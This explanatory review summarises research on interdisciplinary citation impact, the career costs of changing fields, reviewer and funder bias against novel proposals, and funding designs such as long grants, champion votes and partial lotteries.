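Researchers can cross fields by reading widely, without leaving their own. Studies of papers that draw on other fields have reached opposite conclusions about whether greater distance between the fields helps or hurts.

Larivière, Haustein and Börner (2015), in *Long-Distance Interdisciplinarity Leads to Higher Scientific Impact*, studied 9.2 million papers from 2000 to 2012. For each pair of subdisciplines that papers cite together, they calculated how often those papers were cited relative to the average for papers of the same subdiscipline and year. When they sorted the pairs into ten groups by distance on a map of science, the mean citation rate rose steadily from 1.26 times the average for the closest pairs to 1.72 times for the most distant.

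In 70 per cent of the pairs, the papers were cited more than expected for both subdisciplines, and they fell short for both in only 3 per cent. But the gain from distance was uneven. The median hardly changed across the four most distant groups (1.48 to 1.50), so a few highly cited pairs produced most of the further rise. Distance made almost no difference in brain research or infectious diseases, but distant pairs in the humanities had about twice the citation rate of close ones.

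Yegros-Yegros, Rafols and D'Este (2015), in *Does Interdisciplinary Research Lead to Higher Citation Impact?*, found that distance went with fewer citations. They studied 62,408 articles from 2005 in cell biology, electrical engineering, food science and one branch of physics, and counted citations over five years. They separated three features of a reference list:

- Variety is the number of fields it includes.
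- Balance is how evenly the references are spread among those fields.
- Disparity is the average distance between the fields.

Articles with more variety received more citations, but those with more balance or disparity received fewer. A standard index that combines the three was unrelated to citations because the separate effects cancelled out. The most successful articles had a clear main discipline and a few references to each of several neighbouring fields.

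Yegros-Yegros and colleagues describe all three relationships as an inverted U, in which a moderate amount is best. For disparity, they estimated the peak at about 0.29, but the average article scored 0.58. Few articles were below the peak, so for nearly all of them greater disparity went with fewer citations. The effect was small, with one standard deviation more disparity going with roughly 5 per cent fewer citations for an article with an average number of them. For variety, the peak was at about 18 fields, far more than most articles cite.

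Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each team counted. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues compared articles, while Larivière and colleagues compared pairs of subdisciplines. A paper that cites ten subdisciplines contributes to 45 pairs, but one that cites two contributes to a single pair. Papers citing at least five subdisciplines were cited more than average, so counting by pairs gives the most weight to papers that tend to be cited more. Distant pairs are also more likely to appear in long, wide-ranging reference lists. The apparent citation benefit of distance may therefore be partly a benefit of variety, which Yegros-Yegros and colleagues also found.

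They also criticise the map used by Larivière and colleagues. It flattens the relationships among 554 subdisciplines into two dimensions, which may distort some of the distances between them, as a flat map of the world distorts the distances between cities.

How long citations are counted also matters. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel (2015), in *Interdisciplinarity and Impact*, studied about 646,000 articles from 2001 and compared articles within the same journal, allowing for the number of authors, pages and references. The table shows how citations change when each feature rises by one standard deviation. The figure in brackets is not statistically significant.

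| Feature | Citations over 3 years | Citations over 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | −1.3% | +1.5% |
| Balance | (−0.2%) | −2.5% |
| Disparity | −2.4% | +5.8% |

Distance is a disadvantage at first and an advantage later, so a five-year count like that of Yegros-Yegros and colleagues could easily miss the later gain. Timing is unlikely to explain the results of Larivière and colleagues, however, because distance still looked beneficial even though many of the papers they studied were only a few years old.

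The comparison within journals is the most convincing of the three, because it tracks citations for the longest time and separates distance from the number of references. It suggests a modest long-run benefit, much smaller than the 3.5-fold difference for expeditions. Papers that draw evenly on different fields are cited less, which also supports the earlier finding that papers with unusual sources do best when they keep a conventional core. Wang, Thijs and Glänzel cannot tell whether evenly mixed work is harder to do well or whether specialists fail to appreciate it.

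### What it costs a career

Working across fields takes time that could go into writing papers. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues note that people from different disciplines have to agree on terms and standards, deal with more administration and often travel to meet. They also describe interviews in which researchers on interdisciplinary projects reported poor career structures, low esteem among colleagues and difficulty publishing in highly ranked journals. Unger, Erhard and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance*, cite evidence that interdisciplinary research can increase impact but reduce productivity.

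The link between switching topics and output seems to depend on career stage. Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics*, found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than others during the first 12 years of their careers and more afterward. Switching may not cause these differences in output. Zeng and colleagues suggest that some young scientists switch because their first topic is too difficult to yield results, and established scientists may switch more because they have the staff and money to run several projects.

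The delay in citations also hurts young researchers more, because those who need a job soon after finishing a doctorate will be judged during the years when drawing on a distant field lowers their citations.

Unger and colleagues followed 4,003 physicists and 4,097 psychologists for six years after they received doctorates from American universities. They measured the distance between the fields of the journals in which each person published, and counted each paper's citations over three years. Among psychologists, an increase of one standard deviation in distance was associated with about 10 per cent fewer citations, but distance made no measurable difference among physicists. Unger and colleagues think physicists share enough basic theory and method to absorb work from other fields, whereas psychologists belong to competing schools and may need to show which one they support.

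Spreading papers evenly among fields was associated with nearly 30 per cent fewer citations in both physics and psychology. Publishing unusual combinations of fields was associated with slightly more citations, about 9 per cent more in physics and 3 per cent more in psychology. So a young researcher may do well with an unusual combination, provided they also have a main line of work. The sample includes only people who published at least two articles after their doctorate, so it leaves out anyone whose attempt to combine fields went so badly that they published fewer or left research.

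The penalty for changing fields can begin as early as doctoral admissions. Sidney Xiang and colleagues analysed 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university from 2013 to 2023, 38.5 per cent of which came from people moving to a different field. Applicants who made an average-sized move were 5.3 per cent less likely to be admitted than comparable applicants who stayed in their field. Because the university admitted 15 per cent of applicants, the difference is only 0.8 percentage points, equivalent to a drop of 0.06 points in undergraduate grade average on a four-point scale.

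Students who had changed field also took longer to graduate or were less likely to graduate. At any given time, their rate of graduating was 10.7 per cent lower, though the data are consistent with anything from about 1 to 19 per cent. A committee that demands more of applicants from other fields should admit unusually able ones, so the gap might be larger for applicants in general. But students who change field may also differ in other ways, such as their commitment to an academic career, and Xiang and colleagues do not claim that the change itself caused the lower rate.

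They found no gain in publications or citations to compensate, either on average or in students' chances of ranking in the top fifth of their year. This does not rule out a higher chance of exceptional success, because the top fifth is a much lower threshold than the top 1 per cent, and the early publications had little time to attract citations.

Wang, Thijs and Glänzel cite a more encouraging study of jobs, by Millar, which found that doctoral graduates with interdisciplinary dissertations had better job placements and published more. The comparison excludes students who dropped out. The graduates also differed from the applicants who changed field. A student who combines two fields in a dissertation can keep the training, contacts and job market of the first, whereas someone who switches has to build much of that again.

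## Do reviewers and funders turn novel work down?

Grant reviewers tend to mark down the most novel proposals, and several funders are less likely to back researchers who have published highly novel work. Journals seem to do the opposite. At 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, manuscripts with unusual combinations of references were somewhat more likely to be accepted. There is much stronger evidence that funders turn novel work down than that they are wrong to do so.

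### An experiment with grant reviewers

The best-designed study, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), took place inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school invited short proposals for research on an endocrine (hormonal) disease and received 150, each by a single author. The 12 best each won $2,500, and a second round offered $1 million in research grants. The team recruited 142 well-published faculty members and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it and without conferring.

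Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the fraction of its pairs of index terms that had never appeared together in the published literature. A librarian chose the terms for each proposal from the Medical Subject Headings. The average proposal had about 12 terms, which make 66 pairs. If six of those pairs were new, its novelty would be 6/66, or 9 per cent.

Proposals that were more novel received lower scores. In the main model, the most novel proposal scores 2.7 points lower than the least novel, a difference of about one standard deviation of all the scores. *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), an earlier version of the study, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in novelty lowered a proposal's rank by about seven places out of 150.

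At low levels of novelty, however, scores rose as proposals became more novel, and most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Reviewers seem to have wanted some novelty but not too much, even though the school had encouraged unconventional ideas.

Reviewers were also harsher on work close to their own. Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness by comparing a proposal's index terms with those of the reviewer's publications. The most distant reviewers gave scores about a point higher than the closest reviewers did. This is separate from the novelty penalty, because a proposal can be unlike anything published and still be closer to one reviewer's specialty than another's. Reviewers close to a subject did not penalize novelty more than other reviewers did.

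Boudreau and colleagues think specialists were harsher more likely because they notice more faults than because of rivalry. If reviewers were trying to hold back competitors, their harshness should have jumped for the work closest to their own, but it rose smoothly as the work got closer. The choice of reviewer greatly affected the rankings. Ranking the proposals by their closest reviewer's score instead of their average score moved them by 32 places on average.

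Random assignment supports the finding about closeness much better than the one about novelty. Reviewers were randomly assigned to proposals, so closeness itself must have lowered the scores. Novelty can't be randomly assigned, so its estimate depends on statistical controls for the proposal's topic, length and references and for its author's record. The team had those data for only 689 of the scores, which is roughly 50 proposals at about 14 scores each. The most novel fifth may therefore have been only about ten proposals.

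### Applicants with novel records

Studies of large funders mostly reach the same conclusion, but they usually measure the novelty of an applicant's past papers, not of the proposal. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research for the European Union, is a demanding test because it was set up to support "high risk/high gain" work. Veugelers, Wang and Stephan (2022) analysed 8,688 ERC applications from 2007 to 2013 in *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*. They called an applicant highly novel if at least one paper from the previous five years was in the top 1 per cent of its field for first-time combinations. About 14 per cent of applicants met this standard.

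The raw success rates show no strong overall penalty for novelty. One appears only when Veugelers and colleagues compare applicants with similar records. It doesn't show in the raw rates because applicants who publish a lot are more likely to have both a highly novel paper and a highly cited one, and ERC panels strongly favour highly cited applicants. The table converts the estimates into approximate chances of funding, assuming a 10 per cent chance for an applicant with neither kind of paper, which is close to the ERC's overall success rate. "Highly cited" means having a paper in the top 1 per cent of its field by citations.

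| Applicant's recent papers | Approximate chance of funding |
|---|---|
| Neither highly novel nor highly cited | 10% |
| Highly novel only | 7% |
| Highly cited only | 20% |
| Both | 15% |

The penalty was somewhat smaller when the threshold for novelty was the top 5 per cent, and when the measure was a version of tail novelty. As in the medical school, extreme novelty seems to carry the largest penalty.

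The penalty was about the same in both rounds, so hasty reading of CVs is unlikely to be the main cause. Veugelers and colleagues had expected a larger penalty in the first round, when panels have little time and may rely on citations and journals' standing. Relying on journals' standing could put novel researchers at a disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues had found that novel papers appear in journals with lower impact factors than expected.

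*Do funding agencies select and enable novel research* (2025), the later, published version, reports a larger penalty for early-career applicants and for those outside top institutions. The career difference looks weak in the 2022 figures. If both applicants start with a 10 per cent chance, a highly novel record lowers an early-career applicant's chance to 6.8 per cent and an established applicant's to 7.3 per cent, a gap well within the margin of error.

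Rejection may also discourage novel work afterwards. Early-career applicants who failed in the final round became less likely to publish highly novel papers over the next five years, while successful applicants became slightly more likely to do so. Veugelers and colleagues cautiously suggest that the rejected applicants had learned that novelty isn't rewarded.

A Swiss programme shows a larger but less certain penalty. Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin (2021), in *Does It Pay to Do Novel Science?*, studied 255 team applications to SINERGIA, which funds collaborative research aimed at breakthroughs. They counted a scientist as novel if the scientist had published, in the previous three years, a first-time combination that at least 20 later papers reused. With other characteristics held equal, a novel lead applicant lowered a team's chance of funding by 31 percentage points and its grade by 0.7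 on a six-point scale.

Only about 35 applications had a novel lead applicant, however. About ten of them won, or 29 per cent, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. Teams in which more than two thirds of the members were novel were also less likely to win, but teams with a small share of novel members were at no clear disadvantage. The result is harder to dismiss because the reuse rule excludes people whose unusual combinations nobody reused.

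Novel scientists made up 17 per cent of applicants to the SINERGIA competition but only 5 per cent of eligible scientists who did not apply. Much of that gap reflects seniority and publication record, but after allowing for these, Ayoubi and colleagues estimate that novel scientists were still about 15 per cent more likely to apply.

Veugelers and colleagues also describe a 2016 study by Bromham, Dinnage and Hua of more than 18,000 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Program. It found that the more interdisciplinary a proposal was, the lower its chance of funding. Applicants listed the fields relevant to their proposal, and the study scored each proposal by how far apart those fields were, based on how often other proposals combined them. This score has an advantage over the ERC and Swiss measures because it describes the proposal itself. But a proposal can join distant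 fields without being novel, and the lower chance of funding does not show whether the interdisciplinary proposals were as good as the others.

Veugelers and colleagues also review evidence from other countries, which is more mixed. Britain's engineering research council was less likely to fund teams whose members had published evenly across several fields. In France, people with novel records applied more often to programmes for new research areas, but were no more likely to win. In Japan, projects that won competitive grants were more novel on average than those paid for from institutions' internal funds, but Ke and colleagues note that this held only for high-status scientists. Among low-status scientists, the relationship was reversed.

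People other than peer reviewers may also be cautious. The US National Science Foundation once let its staff fund risky projects without outside review, but they routinely spent only a small part of the money available. Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers review evidence of a bias against risky research and consider why applicants, panel members and agencies might each avoid risk.

### Finished manuscripts

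Journals are more receptive to novel work. In *Is novel research worth doing?*, Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) used confidential records of 27,323 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals Cell and Cell Reports and to 47 physical science journals. They measured tail novelty and median conventionality from each manuscript's references. The average acceptance rate was 32 per cent, and the rate for the most novel fifth of manuscripts was 5.9 percentage points higher than for the least novel fifth.

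Conventionality mattered more. The most conventional fifth of manuscripts did 19.9 points better than the least conventional fifth, although Cell's editors preferred less conventional manuscripts. Manuscripts with a conventional core and an unusual tail generally did best, as they do in citations.

Editors accounted for most of the preference for novelty. They were 5.6 percentage points more likely to send a manuscript out for review if it was in the most novel fifth than if it was in the least novel fifth. Reviewers' recommendations had little relation to novelty overall, though reviewers for the physical science journals favoured it. Among manuscripts with equally favourable reviews, editors were 7 percentage points more likely to accept one from the most novel fifth, and at Cell the difference was 18 percentage points.

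Manuscripts that cited a wide range of journals were accepted less often, which resembles the Australian result for interdisciplinary proposals. When the number of different journals cited, relative to the total number of references, was one standard deviation higher, acceptance was 4.6 points lower. So editors may welcome a few unusual pairings but still dislike a wide-ranging reference list.

The main weakness of the journal study is that it lacks many of the rejected manuscripts. Teplitskiy and colleagues could usually score a rejected manuscript only if they found that another journal had published it. The Cell data lack about half of all rejected manuscripts, and the physical science data cover 6,785 of 44,350 submissions. If novel manuscripts were less likely than ordinary ones to be published elsewhere after rejection, more of their rejections would be missing and their acceptance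 rate would look too high. The team also checked 2,778 Cell submissions for which it had the original text, and novelty again predicted acceptance. That check accounts for changes made during review, but not for manuscripts that were never published.

The choice of measure explains only part of the difference between the journal and grant results. The journal study used tail novelty, whereas the main ERC and Swiss results used first-time combinations. But journal editors rewarded extreme tail novelty, and ERC panels penalised it, though less heavily than first-time combinations.

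Journals may still take longer to process papers that are more novel. *Higher Novelty Longer Handling Process* (2022), an Information Matters essay, reports this pattern in Liang, Mao and Li's study of some 700,000 publications.

Some scientists complain that novelty gets too much credit. According to *How should novelty be valued in science?*, funders and journals value it more and more, and research programmes with little novelty struggle for support. Applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) have to list what makes their project innovative. This complaint and the opposite one, that novelty gets too little credit, can both be right if reviewers reward moderate novelty and mark down extreme novelty, as they did at the medical school.

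### Why proposals and papers fare differently

A finished paper can show that a surprising idea was right, but reviewers have to judge a proposal before the work is done. Teplitskiy and colleagues think this may explain their result. They cite a model by Gross and Bergstrom in which unbiased reviewers select for novelty in papers but against it in proposals, because an idea that would change their minds is one they currently doubt.

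Suppose a reviewer scores proposals by multiplying the value of a result by the chance that it will hold up. A surprising idea worth 100 with a 5 per cent chance scores 5. A routine idea worth 10 with an 80 per cent chance scores 8 and wins the grant. If both projects go ahead anyway and succeed, the surprising paper is worth 100 and the routine one 10, so the reviewer now prefers the surprising one by the same standard. Its author may have had good reasons to put the chance at 20 per cent, but could not prove it before doing the work.

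Selection before submission probably adds to the difference, because editors never see the novel projects that failed before anyone wrote them up.

Grant renewals are an intermediate case, because the panel can see what the first grant produced. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) examined 103,164 funding periods of the NIH's standard research grants between 1980 and 2015, of which 45 per cent led to renewal. They measured novelty by the share of index-term pairs that had first appeared in the biomedical literature within the previous three years. More novel work was more likely to win renewal, whereas the medical school's reviewers gave lower scores to proposals with a similar kind of novelty. This contrast fits the model, but it is not a clean test because every project in the NIH data had already won a grant.

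Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that novelty and risk are different, and they found that risky grants were renewed less often. The table shows how much lower the renewal rate was for the riskiest tenth of grants than for the safest tenth, on each of four measures.

| Measure of risk | What it records | Difference in renewal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Gap between the grant's most and least cited papers | −9.5 points |
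| Disruption | Disruption score of the grant's most disruptive paper | −11.1 points |
| Pivoting | Share of term pairs new to the researcher | −6.9 points |
| Standing out | Share of term pairs absent from other funded proposals in the same area | −4.0 points |

A researcher could therefore gain by working on new topics but lose by moving away from their own earlier ones. The penalty for pivoting was about as large even when the researcher had described the change of direction in the original proposal and the NIH had funded it.

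These figures do not record panel decisions directly. Some researchers whose grants ended never applied for renewal. The first two measures also use citations made after the panel met, so they capture risk that the panel may not have recognised.

### How panels respond to criticism

Discussion can lower a proposal's score even if its supporters and critics start out evenly balanced. Azoulay and Greenblatt cite work by Lane and colleagues (2022), which found that evaluators who see one another's scores before settling on their own tend to lower their scores after a more negative opinion by more than they raise them after a more positive one.

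For example, two reviewers might both give an ordinary proposal a 6, while a divisive one gets a 9 and a 3. Both proposals average 6. If the enthusiast then lowers the 9 to a 7 and the critic raises the 3 to a 4, the divisive proposal's average falls to 5.5, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

Panels that seek consensus may well be unfair to proposals that divide reviewers, but this would hurt novel work only if reviewers disagreed about it more than about other work. The evidence suggests that they don't. Boudreau and colleagues found no wider spread of scores for novel proposals, and Teplitskiy and colleagues found no more disagreement over novel manuscripts. The reviewers in Boudreau's medical school study also worked alone, so discussion cannot have caused the penalty for novelty in that study.

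### Bias or sound judgement?

A panel is biased against novel work if it demands more from a novel proposal than from an ordinary one of equal promise. A lower success rate for novel proposals does not prove bias, because most unusual combinations are worthless and a fair panel might reject most of the very novel proposals it received. Scepticism can also be useful because, as Azoulay and Greenblatt point out, researchers may be overconfident about their own projects.

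The experiment shows that a proposal's score depends on who reads it, but it cannot show which reader is right, because nobody knows how good the proposals really were. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge that highly novel ideas may simply have worse prospects on average.

Reviewers also rated feasibility, and in the 2012 version only a minority of the novelty penalty could be linked to doubts about whether a proposal would work. Reviewers also thought the very novel proposals would matter less. They may have misunderstood these proposals or judged them accurately.

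Less distinguished records do not explain why applicants with highly novel papers did worse in the ERC study, because the difference remained among applicants with highly cited papers. But Veugelers and colleagues could not see the proposals or the reviewers' comments, so the applicants with novel papers may have submitted weaker plans. It is also hard to tell from the Swiss and Australian studies whether the panels were biased or the proposals were weaker.

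Azoulay and Greenblatt come closest to separating the two, because they look at what happened after the decision. If panels hold risky work to a higher standard, the risky projects that get through should turn out better than the safe ones. Among renewed grants, the riskier ones did produce papers that patents cited more often. This held on all four measures, although for extreme outcomes the result reversed after adjusting for the number and quality of papers from the first grant.

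They also found that the penalty for risk was generally heavier for new investigators and in novel areas of research, though some of these estimates are imprecise. Reviewers know least about the likely value of such work, so Azoulay and Greenblatt argue that funders should be most willing to experiment there.

Risky grants could also have better results when the panel is fair. Suppose a panel funds every project with a predicted value of at least 5. Four safe projects have predicted values of 4, 5, 5 and 6, and four risky ones have 1, 2, 5 and 9. The panel funds three safe projects, which average 5.3, and two risky ones, which average 7. It funds a smaller share of the risky projects, and those it funds have better results, even though it applies the same standard to all eight. Comparing only the projects that barely passed would avoid this problem, since they are worth 5 in both groups,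 but Azoulay and Greenblatt could not identify these grants because they did not have the panels' scores.

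## How can a funder back work whose results vary widely?

A funder can back work whose results vary widely by spreading its money over many independent projects and not punishing researchers for early failures. The best evidence is for long grants to individual scientists, although it comes from comparing groups that were not randomly assigned. Funders have also tried choosing winners by lottery, letting a single reviewer choose a winner, and giving small exploratory grants. Most of these trials are too recent or too small to show whether the methods lead to more breakthroughs.

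### When spread is worth paying for

Suppose a funder can support ten safe projects or ten risky ones. A safe project always produces a result worth 10. A risky project has a 10 per cent chance of a result worth 100 and otherwise produces nothing, so it is also worth 10 on average. The table shows the average value of each set of ten.

| What matters to the funder | Ten safe projects | Ten risky projects |
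|---|---|---|
| Only the best result | 10 | 65 |
| All results added together | 100 | 100 |
| All results added together, if each failure does 5 worth of harm | 100 | 55 |

The risky projects have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰), so their best result is worth 65 on average. The first row applies to a funder looking for one working vaccine, while the second is closer to the situation of a funder paying for surveys of fish stocks. The third applies when a failed project can injure somebody.

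Franzoni and Stephan (2021), in *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, argue that such harm is rare in research, because most failed projects leave things as they were. They also warn against a loose comparison with finance, where prices adjust until risky investments offer higher returns. Science has no such mechanism, so a risky project may simply be a poor one.

If 100 independent papers each have a 1 per cent chance of becoming a hit, the chance of at least one hit is 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Among the articles from 2001, highly novel papers had 57 per cent higher odds of being a hit. That increase would raise each paper's chance to about 1.56 per cent and the chance of at least one hit among the 100 to about 79 per cent.

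That calculation assumes that novelty causes the higher odds. If it does not, a funder who persuaded scientists to combine unusual sources might still have only a 63 per cent chance. The calculation also counts only published papers. If 100 unusual projects led to only 64 papers, the chance would fall to 63 per cent.

Whether papers succeed independently of one another matters even more. Suppose the 100 ordinary papers fall into ten groups of ten, and the papers in each group succeed or fail together because they rely on the same idea. The expected number of hits is still one, but the chance of getting at least one falls to just under 10 per cent. So a funder who needs at least one hit may gain more by backing many separate ideas than by choosing somewhat more novel ones.

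### Why scientists avoid the risks

A funder that backs 100 risky projects, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, can expect about ten successes, but a scientist with one such project has a 90 per cent chance of ending up with nothing. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the scientific community cannot fully protect scientists from this bad luck, because it cannot tell whether a project failed because it was risky or because the scientist put in too little effort.

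In their main example, each scientist chooses a level of risk, r, and a level of effort, e, both between 0 and 1. At full effort, r is the chance that the project yields nothing publishable. A published result is worth r on average, so riskier projects fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. A project's expected value is

e × r × (1 − r)

At full effort, a cautious project (r = 0.2) and a reckless one (r = 0.8) both have an expected value of 0.16. The best level of risk is r = 0.5, which gives 0.25.

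If everyone could see how hard scientists worked, the community could pay all hard workers the same whatever their results, and they would have no reason to avoid the best level of risk. When effort is hidden, equal pay would also reward idleness, so the community pays more for publications, which discourages risk.

Very large rewards for major discoveries could restore the incentive to take risks, but they would leave many hard-working scientists with little. Scientists largely set their own rewards, through hiring, promotion and prizes, and they prefer a more even system, which encourages more cautious work. In the example, a project's expected value falls by 19 per cent, from 0.25 to about 0.20.

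Gross and Bergstrom prove this result only for cases where effort affects the chance of publication but not the value of what a scientist publishes, though a second numerical example suggests that it holds more widely. The two also assume that all scientists are alike and each attempt a single project, whereas real scientists can mix safe and risky projects and often salvage something from a failure. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Stephen Curry of the Research on Research Institute questions a more basic assumption, saying he is not sure that scientists who take greater risks are more likely to make important discoveries.

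If the model is roughly right, a special fund for risky research will achieve little when it judges applicants by what their last grant produced. Many such funds do ask for past results. Gross and Bergstrom think this may be a reasonable compromise when funders can check only what researchers have produced, but it again penalizes researchers whose projects fail.

Journals can remove some of the penalty for null results through Registered Reports, in which they accept a study for publication before anyone knows the results. A researcher then gets a paper even if the experiment finds nothing. But reviewers have to approve the design in advance, so the format may work against ideas that depart from mainstream opinion.

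### Long grants that tolerate failure

Hector Chade and Jeroen Swinkels studied a similar problem in companies. They concluded, according to Kellogg Insight, that employers should reward the successes of risky projects handsomely and be lenient when such projects fail. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American funder of biomedical research, similarly tolerates early failure, lets scientists change direction and appoints them for long, renewable terms. Those terms lasted five years during the period covered by the main study of its grants. Standard grants from the NIH, the main public funder, are tied more closely to a particular project and its results.

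In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso compared Howard Hughes investigators with NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier records resembled the investigators', then examined how each group's work changed after the appointments. They estimate that a Howard Hughes appointment increased a scientist's publications by 39 per cent and the number of their papers among the most-cited 1 per cent by 96 per cent.

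Top papers increased more than papers overall, so the share of the investigators' work that reached the top 1 per cent was about 1.4 times as large (1.96/1.39). The investigators also had more flops, meaning papers that did worse than their least-cited work from before the appointment. Some of the extra flops may reflect the larger number of papers. But we would expect both more successes and more failures if the scientists were taking greater risks, and they also moved into newer topics.

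The study cannot show that tolerance of failure caused the difference. The institute chooses people it expects to do well, and may recognise promise that doesn't show in a publication record. Its appointments also bring money and prestige. Azoulay's explanation, in MIT News, is that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished".

Choosing people instead of projects may change panels' decisions less than one might expect. Simsek, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2024), in *Do grant proposal texts matter for funding decisions?*, ran an experiment with the Dutch Research Council in a competition for early-career grants of €800,000. Half of the panel members, chosen at random, saw each applicant's CV and full proposal, while the other half saw the CV and a one-paragraph summary of the proposal. Withholding the full proposals had no detectable effect on the rankings.

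A funder might therefore save applicants a lot of writing without choosing very different people. But this would not necessarily favour adventurous researchers, since European Research Council panels preferred highly cited applicants and were less likely to fund those with highly novel papers. Some programmes for risky research instead hide applicants' identities so that reviewers judge only the idea. These studies don't test which of the two approaches produces more hits for the same money.

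### Scoring value and probability separately

Reviewers may give too much weight to what could go wrong. *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance* reports that in mock evaluations, a proposal's risks predicted reviewers' scores more strongly than its strengths did. Under the NIH procedure that Franzoni and Stephan describe, reviewers rate five criteria and then choose an overall score without a formula. A reviewer can therefore dismiss a potentially very valuable project because it seems unlikely to work.

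Franzoni and Stephan would instead ask reviewers to rate the value of the main result from 0 to 100 and estimate the probability of achieving it. The funder would then multiply the two. Reviewers would do the same for any likely by-product. For example, scientists building IceCube, an observatory inside the Antarctic ice that detects particles called neutrinos, also learned things about deep ice that helped glaciologists.

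Suppose a project has a 20 per cent chance of a main result worth 80 and, independently, a 50 per cent chance of a by-product worth 30. Its expected value is 16 + 15 = 31. The formula that Franzoni and Stephan give is

u₁P₁ + u₂P₂ + (u₁ + u₂)P₁P₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the values of the two results and P₁ and P₂ are their probabilities. This gives 42, because the last term counts the cases in which both results occur a second time. A funder who adopts the method should leave that term out, or it will overrate projects with likely by-products.

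Even with that correction, expected value does not favour risky work. A 10 per cent chance of a result worth 100 has the same expected value as a 50 per cent chance of a result worth 20, but a funder who needs one outstanding result should prefer the first. Franzoni and Stephan suggest also calculating the standard deviation, so that a funder can decide how to treat the spread of possible results. They propose that a programme for risky research ignore the spread, which removes a penalty on risky projects but does not give them an advantage.

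The method also depends on whether reviewers can estimate the probabilities. Two reviewers might both write down 20 per cent, one knowing that the technique has worked in a fifth of earlier attempts and the other guessing. Franzoni and Stephan propose asking reviewers how much they know before they score, and using a separate process for proposals that nobody can judge. They say the benefits of their approach are untested and call for experiments.

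### Proposals that divide reviewers

Funders could also look for proposals that some reviewers love and others dislike. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, reviews 52 published experiments on peer review and argues that we should expect reviewers to disagree about work at the frontier of knowledge, where specialists with slightly different training notice different things. If so, averaging their scores may discard useful information.

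Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, found that scientists value disagreement among reviewers as well as a high average score, especially when they know the subject well. Accounting for this preference would change marginal funding decisions for about 10 per cent of projects. But the preference doesn't show whether projects that divide reviewers would turn out better.

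The direct evidence for preferring proposals that divide reviewers is discouraging. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett, Glisson and Gallo, 2018) examined 227 funded applications in the United States. Applications with better average scores led to more citations, but disagreement among reviewers was unrelated to later citations. The sample contained no rejected applications and was too small to rule out a greater chance of rare hits among divisive proposals. Preferring divisive proposals would not necessarily help novel ones either, since reviewers in the medical school experiment did not disagree more about novel proposals than about others.

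A champion rule, also known as a wildcard or golden ticket, lets one enthusiastic reviewer overrule the others. The Danish Villum Foundation uses one in its Villum Experiment programme, which offers 1–2 million kroner for up to two years. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment selection process* (2025), three members of a 21-person panel rate each anonymous application independently. Each reviewer can also cast one decisive vote, and the foundation tries to fund every application that receives one. The foundation designed the programme for ideas that might seem too risky or naive to a panel that decides by consensus.

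A reviewer may love a bad proposal. If each of three reviewers independently has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 14 per cent. Limiting each reviewer to one vote reduces this risk, because to vote for the proposal they have to prefer it to every other proposal they have read.

The timing of the vote matters too. *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026) points out that reviewers who vote before seeing their colleagues' opinions may waste the vote on a proposal that would have won anyway. Those who vote afterwards can avoid this, but may hesitate to support a proposal that everyone else dislikes.

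Feliciani explains that there is little evidence about these rules because few projects win funding only through a champion, so a funder may need many years to collect enough of them to study. The Volkswagen Foundation also uses champion votes in some competitions. The US National Science Foundation had been preparing to introduce them but had published no progress report by October 2025.

Researchers at Aarhus University interviewed 24 winners of Villum Experiment grants, who regarded mainstream funding as conservative and controlling. But winners have a reason to like the programme that chose them, and their opinions cannot show whether it funds better research.

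### Lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. This makes sense if, as Boudreau interprets the experiments, reviewers can recognise poor work but cannot reliably rank good work.

A lottery can also remove some of the penalty for novelty. Suppose 100 proposals pass the first review, ten of them highly novel, and there is money for 30. If a panel funded novel proposals at 70 per cent of the rate for others, a penalty similar to that estimated for applicants to the European Research Council, about two would win. In a lottery, three would win on average. A lottery therefore funds novel proposals at the same rate as others but does not favour them, and it helps only those that have passed the first review. It also discards any useful information in the panel's rankings.

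The British Academy, which supports the humanities and social sciences, began using a partial lottery for its small research grants in 2022. Its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) reports that applications rose from about 600 to over 1,100 a round, and that about 60 per cent now reach the draw. The 2025 round had 1,200 applications for 212 grants of up to £10,000. If 60 per cent of them reached the draw, each application in the draw had about a 29 per cent chance of winning.

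Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17 per cent of awards after the Academy moved to a lottery, up from 11 per cent. But their share of applications also rose by six percentage points, from 13 to 19 per cent, so the lottery may have raised their share of awards mainly by encouraging more of them to apply. Thomas, Barnett and Emond, who analysed the lottery's effect on who applied, also found a disproportionate rise in applications from these groups. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because three years was too short to learn about the research itself.

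Lotteries also create fair comparisons. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues) used a lottery run by the Health Research Council of New Zealand to compare shortlisted applicants who won funding with those who did not. It followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years.

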